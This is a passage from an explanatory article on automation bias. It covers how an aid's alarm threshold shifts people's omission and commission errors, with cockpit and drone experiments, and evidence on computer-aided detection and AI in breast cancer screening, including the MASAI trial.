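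The separation is not complete, because an assurance may also be harder to refute. A model can disprove an alarm by finding a check that exists, but to disprove an assurance it has to establish that no check exists. When results were counted by function instead of by single claim, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of 57 functions, but every false assurance in only 36. This test used one model. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, so the pattern is not universal. The medical experiment showed no obvious sign of it either. When the tool falsely denied a real finding, the four models' error rates were close to their overall rates, though there were very few such cases.

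Liu and Gao wrote the analysis software and the false notes themselves, whereas commercial tools word their output differently and make different mistakes. They tested models on short functions in isolation, and many of the results for single models are based on only 60 to 90 functions. Neither experiment tested omission errors, because a false assurance is an explicit statement that a model can check.

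## How does an aid's alarm threshold change which error its users make?

When an aid only gives alarms, each miss is an opportunity for an omission error and each false alarm is an opportunity for a commission error. The number of each depends on how well the aid can tell problems from normal cases and on its alarm threshold, the amount of evidence at which it signals. An imperfect aid will make mistakes at any threshold, but the designer's choice of threshold largely determines whether they are misses or false alarms.

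### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested a display that warned pilots about aircraft on course to pass within three miles. Such warnings depend on predicted flight paths, which become less certain the further ahead they extend. Some aircraft predicted to pass at four miles will come closer than three, and some predicted to pass at two miles will stay clear. Warning only about predicted distances under two miles would therefore cause few false alarms but miss many real conflicts, and raising the threshold to five miles would have the opposite effect.

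Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each case as a score. Cases with a problem tend to score higher than cases without one, but the two sets of scores overlap. The aid signals whenever a score exceeds the threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of problem cases above the threshold (the aid's sensitivity). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of problem-free cases above it (one minus its specificity). Lowering the threshold raises both rates because more cases of both kinds exceed it.

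The distance between the two sets of scores is the aid's power to discriminate, called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) simulated aids for checking bags on a subway. An aid that caught 70% of forbidden items and flagged 30% of harmless bags had a d′ of 1.05, and one with rates of 90% and 10% had a d′ of 2.56. Moving a detector's threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, so reducing both requires a larger d′.

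Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, say that designers have generally chosen low thresholds because a missed danger usually seems worse than a needless alarm. When problems are rare, most alarms can then be false, since even a small false-alarm rate applies to a huge number of normal cases. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that false alarms often outnumber true ones even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds.

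### Counting the opportunities for each error

Suppose an aid screens N cases, and a proportion p of them contain a problem. It will miss N × p × (1 − H) problems and raise N × (1 − p) × F false alarms, and these are the error opportunities. Users turn only some of them into errors. If m is the rate at which users miss a problem when the aid is silent, and c is the rate at which they follow a false alarm, then:

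Expected omission errors = N × p × (1 − H) × m

Expected commission errors = N × (1 − p) × F × c

Calculating excess errors requires subtracting from m and c the rates at which people without the aid make the same mistakes on the same cases.

In an invented example, an aid screens 10,000 cases, 60 of which contain a problem. When the aid does not flag a problem, users miss it 60% of the time, compared with 30% without the aid. They act on 5% of false alarms, and would have acted on 3% of the same cases without the aid.

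| | High threshold (H = 0.85, F = 0.10) | Low threshold (H = 0.95, F = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the aid misses | 9 | 3 |
| Omission errors with the aid | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Omission errors without it, same cases | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| **Excess omission errors** | **2.7** | **0.9** |
| False alarms | 994 | 1,988 |
| Commission errors with the aid | 49.7 | 99.4 |
| Commission errors without it, same cases | 29.8 | 59.6 |
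| **Excess commission errors** | **19.9** | **39.8** |

The low threshold avoids 1.8 excess omissions and adds about 20 excess commissions, or 11 for each omission avoided. That is worthwhile if a commission error means a second look at an X-ray and an omission error means an untreated cancer, but not if each commission error means shutting down a healthy engine.

The example makes the low threshold look slightly better than it should, because its d′ is 2.49 and the high threshold's is 2.32, so the two settings imply slightly different detectors. A detector with a d′ of 2.32 would catch 93% of problems at a false-alarm rate of 20%. That would leave about 1.3 excess omissions instead of 0.9 and increase the number of commissions added per omission avoided to about 14.

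So far, we have assumed that m and c are the same at both thresholds. The omission result does not depend much on this assumption. Even if users of the low-threshold aid missed every problem it failed to flag, there would be 2.1 excess omissions, still fewer than 2.7. The commission result depends on it much more, because a fall in c from 5% to 4% would cancel the whole increase.

However, users who have become more sceptical of alarms may also dismiss correct ones. The low-threshold aid gives 57 correct alarms, and if users dismissed an extra 3% of them, they would miss 1.7 more problems, almost as many as the excess omissions that the lower threshold avoids. These missed problems are not omission errors, but the harm is the same. Counting only omission and commission errors can therefore make a low threshold look safer than it is.

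### How users should adjust, in theory

People who work with an aid also have their own threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they act. According to earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people lower this threshold after an alarm and raise it after silence, but by less than would be ideal. That would explain why both m and c are higher with an aid than without one.

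Alberdi and colleagues describe another way a sensitive aid can raise m. A clinic or control room can respond to only a limited number of alarms, so users who get more alarms may demand stronger evidence before acting on anything the aid has not flagged. They may then miss a borderline problem they would have caught without the aid, even if they miss fewer problems overall.

The size of these adjustments should depend on how trustworthy each output is. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain what Meyer's analysis of rational responses to warnings implies. Compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend only on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Reliance (taking no action because the aid is silent) should depend only on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that are free of problems.

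In the invented example, 4.9% of alarms are correct at the high threshold and 2.8% at the low one. Silence is wrong about once in 1,000 cases at the high threshold and once in 2,650 at the low one. Users who reasoned this way would respond to the lower threshold by following fewer alarms and checking less when there was no alarm. So c would fall and m would rise, and each change would partly offset the shift in error opportunities.

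It is less certain whether people do adjust. In Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students judged signals in a simulated production process. They adapted partly to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), by contrast, participants tended to ignore poor cues and use only highly valid ones.

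### Crying wolf

The "cry wolf" effect is the loss of compliance after many false alarms. Wickens and colleagues measured it with 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for failures. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that never erred. Two more groups had aids that their designers rated as 60% reliable. The aid prone to false alarms made three false alarms and one miss out of ten, and the aid prone to misses made one false alarm and three misses. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

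| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, while busy | 19 s (from failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges, while not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

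Just three false alarms led the busy pilots to take 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. They detected fewer than half of the failures, although the aid signalled nearly all of them and pilots with no aid detected 92%. Most of their misses must have followed correct alarms, so these were neither omission nor commission errors.

Pilots using the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly after an alarm as those using the perfect aid, but between alarms they watched the gauges more than pilots without any aid did. This extra watching did not protect them once they were busy. The percentages are rough because each pilot faced only ten failures, split between quiet and busy periods, but the eye movements show the two responses separately.

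### Do false alarms reduce reliance too?

If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would not reduce users' trust in the aid's silence. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) concluded that the two are "relatively independent of each other". In their two drone simulations, with 32 and 24 participants, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

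Dixon later interpreted the same results more cautiously, noting with Wickens and McCarley that false alarms had appeared to affect both responses but that the measures had been too insensitive to establish this. The eye movements in the table also suggest an effect on both. Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms spent twice as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, though their aid missed only one failure in ten.

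The experiment by Dixon and colleagues mentioned earlier was a sharper test. Its 32 students steered with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One aid caught all 40 of these failures but also raised 32 false alarms. Another raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Each student knew which kind of error the aid would make.

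Those with the first aid seem to have watched the gauge even while the aid was silent. Before any alarm or failure, their average steering error was 243, against 182 with the aid that missed failures and probably 98 with a perfect aid. (The text gives 98 for students without an aid and 131 for those with a perfect one, but it also says the perfect aid helped, so the figures are probably swapped.) Their error was also higher than with the perfect aid on trials with no alarm. The difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

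False alarms also slowed responses to correct alarms, from 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid to 1.69 seconds. The students still accepted 93% of the correct alarms, so the cry-wolf effect in this experiment was mostly that students double-checked alarms rather than ignoring them. Misses did not weaken compliance in the same way. Students responded in 0.37 seconds to alarms from the aid that missed failures.

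The same experiment gives values for m and c. Students followed 35% of the false alarms, about 11 commission errors each. They overlooked 5% of the failures that the other aid missed, fewer than two omission errors each. In Skitka's flying task, where the aid missed far fewer events, participants overlooked 41% of those it missed. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem to catch most of an aid's misses when misses are so common that the aid's silence is weak evidence that all is well. The 35% and 5% are total errors, not excess errors, because Dixon and colleagues give no unaided rates for the same trials.

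### Why the effect might be lopsided

Wiczorek and colleagues report that Rice and McCarley found the same asymmetry in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011). False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Rice and McCarley suggested that people notice false alarms more easily. A false alarm interrupts the user, but a miss may never be discovered.

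To test this explanation, Wiczorek and colleagues made both kinds of mistake equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red "threat" or green "no threat" cue preceded each image, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. In two groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time, while red cues were correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Students relied on the green cues only if the red ones were correct 95% of the time. The other two groups differed in the accuracy of their green cues, which had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones.

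The asymmetry remained when false alarms and misses were equally visible, so noticeability alone cannot explain it. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, also cite evidence that false alarms discourage use more than misses do when the two look alike. They tested whether people favour an aid whose bias matches their own and found no such tendency.

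Wiczorek and colleagues propose that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign that an aid is unreliable makes them reluctant to accept that all is well. This may be right, but their aid showed a green cue to indicate that all was well, and people may respond differently to an aid that stays silent when it detects no problem.

False alarms affect reliance in several experiments, while misses have little visible effect on compliance. This evidence favours partial dependence between reliance and compliance over full independence, but it does not settle whether there are two kinds of trust or one. Dixon and colleagues say that a one-sided pattern like theirs cannot rule out a single process.

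Lower reliance helps prevent omission errors, since people who distrust an aid's silence keep looking. A low threshold could then reduce omissions in two ways, because the aid would miss fewer events and its users would check more closely. But this checking takes attention from other tasks, and busy users may not have enough to spare.

### A low threshold that helped

False alarms are not always this harmful. Wickens and Colcombe tested their traffic display on two groups of 12 student pilots, who also had to keep a cursor on target with a joystick. Over 80 aircraft, a two-level alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for the first group, and four misses and 16 false alarms for the second.

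Pilots whose aid had the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89), and their steering error was smaller (245, compared with 274). The cry-wolf effect was slight, with responses about a second slower in the easier version of the steering task. Pilots who could trust the aid to catch conflicts apparently spent less time looking for them.

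Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in detection. The display was only slightly more accurate in the second experiment, and the comparison is between separate groups of pilots. Their measure also combines both kinds of error, so it does not show how many omission errors the lower threshold prevented.

About 70% of the alarms in that second experiment were correct, compared with 56% in the one by Dixon and colleagues, which may partly explain the different results. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their finding to much lower thresholds or to rare dangers, where most alarms are false. In the invented example, more than 95% of alarms are false. None of these experiments on false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids had a rate close to that, so they are a poor guide to the values of m and c in screening for rare problems.

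### Is it reasonable to ignore a silent aid?

If an aid rarely misses anything, checking when it raises no alarm takes a lot of work and finds little. Alberdi and colleagues call reduced searching in this situation "normative reliance", because it can follow from a correct estimate of the odds. They also cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that people may knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to save their attention for other tasks.

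The invented example shows how strong this argument can be. At the high threshold, the aid is silent in 8,955 cases. If users searched all of them as carefully as they would without an aid, they would find 2.7 more problems, or one for every 3,300 cases. At the low threshold, they would find one for every 8,800 cases. If the extra care took half a minute per case, finding each additional problem would take about 28 hours at the high threshold and 74 hours at the low one. Users who stopped searching carefully would make omission errors, but that might still be the most economical policy.

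Whether it is the best choice depends on how much harm a miss does. Seventy-four hours is worth spending to find a treatable cancer, but not to find a misspelled word. The average can also mislead. Alberdi and colleagues note that the problems an aid makes people miss may be rarer but more serious than those it helps them catch. If so, the total harm could rise while the number of errors falls. An aid could also reduce the risk for most patients but increase it for a particular age or ethnic group.

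People also do not necessarily find the most efficient way to monitor automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often people in a flight simulation should check an automated task while doing others. In this model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, so their behaviour was not simply a good use of limited attention.

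People respond to the apparent penalty for a miss, though not always to the real one. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, let 72 students look again at a blurred image before deciding. A correct answer earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and a second look used up two, so looking again was worthwhile if it prevented an error more than one time in ten. The points were the same for everyone, but some students read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

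Students re-checked more often when they thought they were looking for cancer than when they thought they were sorting tissue. The difference came from students whose aid was prone to false alarms, who frequently re-checked both "target" and "no target" verdicts in the cancer version but re-checked much less in the tissue version. Even when the aid's two verdicts were equally accurate, students re-checked "no target" more often than "target". The same threshold can therefore lead to different amounts of checking, depending on what users believe a miss would mean.

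## What happens when computer-aided detection leaves a cancer unmarked?

In breast screening, clinicians called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer. A reader who misses one usually gets no immediate sign of the mistake. The cancer may later be diagnosed as an interval cancer, which is one that screening did not detect and that doctors find before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier images and others were not, so a rise in their number suggests that readers are missing more, but a single one does not prove a mistake.

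Computer-aided detection software analyses the same images that the reader examines and places prompts on areas that might be cancer. US regulators approved it for mammography in 1998. In the usual procedure, readers first examine the images without the prompts, then look at the prompts to check whether they have overlooked anything. The prompts only draw attention to an area, and the reader judges whether it looks like cancer. A reader who follows the procedure should therefore draw no conclusion from the absence of a prompt.

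When the software misses a cancer, the cancer is called unmarked if there are no prompts on any of the woman's images, and wrongly marked if the only prompts are on healthy areas. If the person reading the images then misses the cancer because it has no prompt, that is an omission error.

### Readers with and without prompts

Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the R2 ImageChecker, then the leading product. The software had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. But it had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them.

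Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the new set with prompts and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The average with prompts in the trial was 76%. Either the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers gave the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers.

| Share of readings that led to a recall | With software | Without software | Difference |
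|---|---|---|---|
| 9 unmarked cancers | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| 11 wrongly marked cancers | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| 10 correctly marked cancers | 81% | 90% | −9 points (not significant) |
| 18 normal cases without prompts | 6% | 12% | −6 points |
| 12 normal cases with prompts | 8% | 13% | −5 points (not significant) |

Both explanations were partly right. Unaided readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, so these were hard cases. But readers who used the software missed another 25% of them, which is the excess omission error.

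Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six cancers were excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The gap is still large, but this comparison includes only five unmarked cancers.

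The six cancers may have been at least partly visible. The software left four of them unmarked, and the published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled those four in about 36% of readings, three times as often as they recalled normal cases without prompts. Readers with software recalled the same four in about 6% of readings, no more often than normal cases. Unaided readers must have seen something suspicious, though it may not have been the cancer. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reports that 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer in Taylor's trial were for an area that contained no cancer.

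The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They planned the unaided group only after seeing the first results. Twelve of the 20 readers with software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Readers with software also recalled fewer cases in every row of the table, including cancers that the software had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but this gap was much wider than the others.

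The readers' earlier experience may have made them more likely to take a lack of prompts as a sign that a case was normal. In each set of 60 cases in Taylor's trial, six to 11 normal cases and only one or two cancers had no prompts, so at least three-quarters of the cases without prompts were normal. In the new set, only two-thirds were. Nobody told the readers about the change, and some did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

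### The best readers lost the most on hard cancers

Taylor's trial allows a fairer comparison because every reader saw every case both with and without prompts, in randomised order. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to find out whether the prompts helped some readers and hindered others, even though they had no effect on average.

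The researchers defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without software. They measured a reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without software. A reader who recalls every cancer and no healthy women scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression to estimate the chance of a recall for each combination of difficulty and ability, with and without prompts, and subtracted one estimate from the other.

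The estimates suggested dividing the readers at an ability of 0.65, which six of them reached, and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, which 15 of them reached. Software raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), but it lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257). Those six readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers without software but only about 26% with it, less than the 29% that the weaker readers recalled without it.

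The loss per reading was about nine times as large as the gain, but it applied to far fewer readings. It amounts to roughly 13 missed cancers in 89 readings, compared with roughly 32 extra cancers found in almost 2,000. An average over the whole trial would show almost no effect, even though some decisions had changed.

The best readers would suffer most because weaker readers missed most of the hard cancers even without the software and could not do much worse. The software also helped least with the hard cancers, correctly marking only 27% of them compared with 82% of the easier ones. A strong reader who had noticed something subtle would therefore often find no prompt to support the suspicion.

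The result for the six best readers needs some caution because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some of the six may have ranked highly partly because of luck in the unaided session, and would then have done worse in another session even without the software. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much because ability and unaided sensitivity were not significantly related, but the p-value of 0.08 is weak reassurance. When they analyzed the cancers that the software had prompted correctly separately from those it had not, the effect was not significant in either group.

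The individual areas that readers marked provide more direct evidence that the missing prompts caused the misses. Alberdi and colleagues describe an analysis of 5,839 reading reports from the same trial. With the software, readers were more likely to examine a cancerous area that had a prompt and to consider it malignant, but less likely to detect one without a prompt or to consider it malignant. The two effects cancelled out on average.

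The chapter also describes two American experiments with similar results. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software. With the software, the radiologists were less likely to identify visible cancers that had no prompt. Zheng and colleagues varied the quality of the prompts shown to seven radiologists and found that poorer prompts led to more missed cancers in unprompted areas.

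### Three routes to a miss

In a 2009 paper on why computer support can make decisions worse, Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways software might lead a reader to miss a cancer that the same reader would have recalled without it.

One explanation is that the reader searches areas without prompts less thoroughly and never sees the cancer. This can happen without carelessness, because a reader who spends time and attention dismissing prompts has less left for the rest of the image. In one evaluation, the R2 software placed about two prompts on each case.

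A reader may also see the suspicious area but take the lack of a prompt to mean that it is not cancer. The software's label warned that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" that had no mark. Researchers who watched readers at work saw this happen anyway. One reader said of a doubtful case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

Finally, software can lead to a missed cancer by raising the reader's threshold for recall. Suppose a reader working alone would recall a woman because of a faint shadow, to be on the safe side. With software, the same reader knows that prompts will follow and provisionally decides against a recall. If no prompt appears, that decision stands. The reader has broken no rule and has not reversed a decision because of the software, so requiring readers to record a decision before seeing the prompts would not prevent this kind of miss.

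The 2004 experiment gives a rough idea of how much reduced search might have contributed. On cases without prompts, unaided readers recalled 46% of cancers and 12% of normal cases, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of 1.07. Readers with software recalled 21% of cancers and 6% of normal cases, a d′ of 0.75. If they had discriminated as well as the unaided readers but applied a stricter threshold, recalling 6% of normal cases, they would have recalled about 32% of the cancers rather than 21%.

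So greater reluctance to recall could account for about 14 of the 25 points, and poorer discrimination for the other 11. Reduced search would appear mainly as poorer discrimination, because a reader who never sees the cancer cannot tell the case from a normal one. The other two routes would both look like reluctance, so this calculation cannot separate them. It also cannot show whether the software made the readers reluctant or whether that group had always been stricter. The split is approximate because there were only nine unmarked cancers.

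Prompts can also lead to misses that are not omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may give less weight to a correct prompt when it appears among several obviously false ones. This form of the cry-wolf effect might explain why readers with the software recalled slightly fewer of the correctly marked cancers than readers without it.

### Where readers look when AI misses a cancer

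Eye tracking can test for reduced search more directly. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors: 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal cases it had marked. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

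| Median across readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 normal cases with false alarms | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without AI but only five or six with it, so the omission rate was about 32 percentage points higher with AI. The software was much newer than the R2 ImageChecker.

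Specificity rose with AI on the normal cases it wrongly flagged, so false alarms did not have the corresponding effect. Readers recalled about 60% of these cases with AI, compared with almost 80% without it, so the AI cannot have caused most of those errors. The images the software flagged must have looked suspicious to people too.

Readers also moved their eyes a little less on the cancers that the AI had missed, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected cancers. Fixations also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news article, gives this result for the missed cancers, but the researchers'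 abstract gives it for the false alarms.

The eye-movement evidence supports reduced search, but the fixation rate fell by only 6%, much less than sensitivity did. The drop could still matter if the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer. Otherwise, many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided against a recall, which would fit the other two routes better.

The researchers also said that the AI's correct outputs did not change how readers looked at the images. This is puzzling for images the AI correctly left unmarked, because a reader cannot tell whether an unmarked image is normal or contains a cancer the AI missed. The test probably showed no change because it included only six normal cases that the AI had handled correctly, too few to reveal a small effect.

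The comparison is less certain because all ten readers worked unaided first. Any memory of the cases should have helped them the second time, so it cannot explain the fall in sensitivity. But the readers may have become less willing to recall patients in general, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Both changes occurred, and the 2004 experiment found much the same pattern. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size in a clinic because it had only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the AI was wrong in nearly half of all cases, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

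Readers can search less of an image and still become more accurate overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them cancers, with and without AI. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 looking at the area that contained a cancer. Total reading time did not change significantly. Overall accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

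Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. The same shift of attention could produce the losses that Taib and colleagues found. Attention moves towards a cancer that the software marks, but if the software marks nothing or the wrong place, the cancer lies in a part of the breast that gets less attention. AI may not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that readers took longer with software and that their gaze changed differently.

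### Older software in American clinics

Cancers and software misses are both far more common in these laboratory tests than in a clinic. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. Unaided readers may therefore miss a larger share of cancers in a clinic than in a test, which would leave fewer that software could cause them to miss. Data from whole screening programmes show the software's net effect under real conditions.

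In two large studies, older detection software was associated with more false alarms but no improvement in cancer detection. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women at 43 American centres, seven of which had adopted the software. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more recalls per 1,000 healthy women. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. A larger follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, also summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

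In 2015, Lehman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the records of 323,973 women, finding no benefit from the software. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and that specificity was almost identical.

The obvious harm in Fenton's study was extra recalls, a sign of commission errors, but British readers in the 2004 experiment recalled fewer healthy women when they used software. Readers evidently do not all adjust their threshold for recall in the same direction. In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists looked for early signs of interval cancers on older mammograms. Software increased the share of cancers they identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer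 they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.5 both with and without software, so the radiologists found more cancers because they recalled more women, and were no better at telling who had cancer.

None of the American programme studies can show how many omission errors the software caused. Sensitivity could have stayed the same because readers ignored the prompts, or because they found about as many cancers with the help of a prompt as they missed for lack of one. Taylor's trial had the same average result, and its reading reports suggested that gains and losses had cancelled out.

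### The MASAI trial

Newer AI has done much better. The largest randomised test is the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared two groups totalling about 105,900 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

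| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the trial was 12% lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rate should have risen if missing prompts had led radiologists to overlook many more cancers than before. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial rules out a large increase but not a small one.

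The gain in sensitivity is only indirect evidence about interval cancers, because sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval together, that screening found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If AI had added those 1.4 detections per 1,000 without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might otherwise have been found at the next round or later.

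The trial also compared AI against a higher standard than most laboratory studies do. Most women in the AI group had their images read by one radiologist instead of two, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial therefore tested whether AI could make up for the loss of a second reader, as well as for any omissions AI caused in the remaining one. For most purposes that is what a health service needs to know, but it does not show how the same radiologist would have performed without AI.

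In this system, a low score may reassure the radiologist, and it also removes the second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian data, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rules, only one radiologist would have examined the rest. Many interval cancers are not visible in time, so the 55% without a top score were not necessarily all avoidable.

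Other studies of AI in screening programmes have found higher detection. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports, and the recall rate did not rise. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI read the images independently and radiologists did not see its result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so a missing mark could not influence them. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI slightly increased detections, with a ratio of 1.04. MASAI's ratio was 1.29, but the two studies used AI too differently for the gap to show that readers do better when they see its output.

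A smaller experiment gave less support for replacing a human reader with AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI alone found 83.6% of cancers and radiologists alone found 84.3% on average. But after a second reader made the final decision, the pair found 85.2% when the first reader was AI and 90.7% when it was a radiologist. Two first readers with nearly equal sensitivity can therefore contribute different amounts to a joint decision.

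Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that MASAI covered one screening round, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Radiologists who have used a reliable system for ten years may search less than those in their first year with it, but the trial could not test that.

### How a tool can help on average and still cause misses

The laboratory studies and MASAI are compatible, because gains on marked cancers can outweigh losses on the others, much as the aid's benefits outweighed its harms in Skitka's flying task:

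Change in sensitivity = (share marked × gain on marked cancers) − (share missed by software × loss on those cancers)

Current AI misses relatively few cancers. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean study by Song and colleagues in which a commercial product missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. Radiologists judged that 62% of the missed cancers had been visible enough to act on. A careful reader could therefore have caught about 95 of them, or 9% of all the cancers in the study, without a prompt.

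The following example uses that 14% and assumes that readers respond to cancers the AI misses as they did to unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment, excluding those that were probably invisible. The rates for marked cancers are invented.

| Cancers found among 1,000 women with cancer | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| 860 cancers that the software marks | 731 (85%) | 791 (92%) |
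| 140 cancers that it misses | 76 (54%) | 46 (33%) |
| Total | 807 | 837 |

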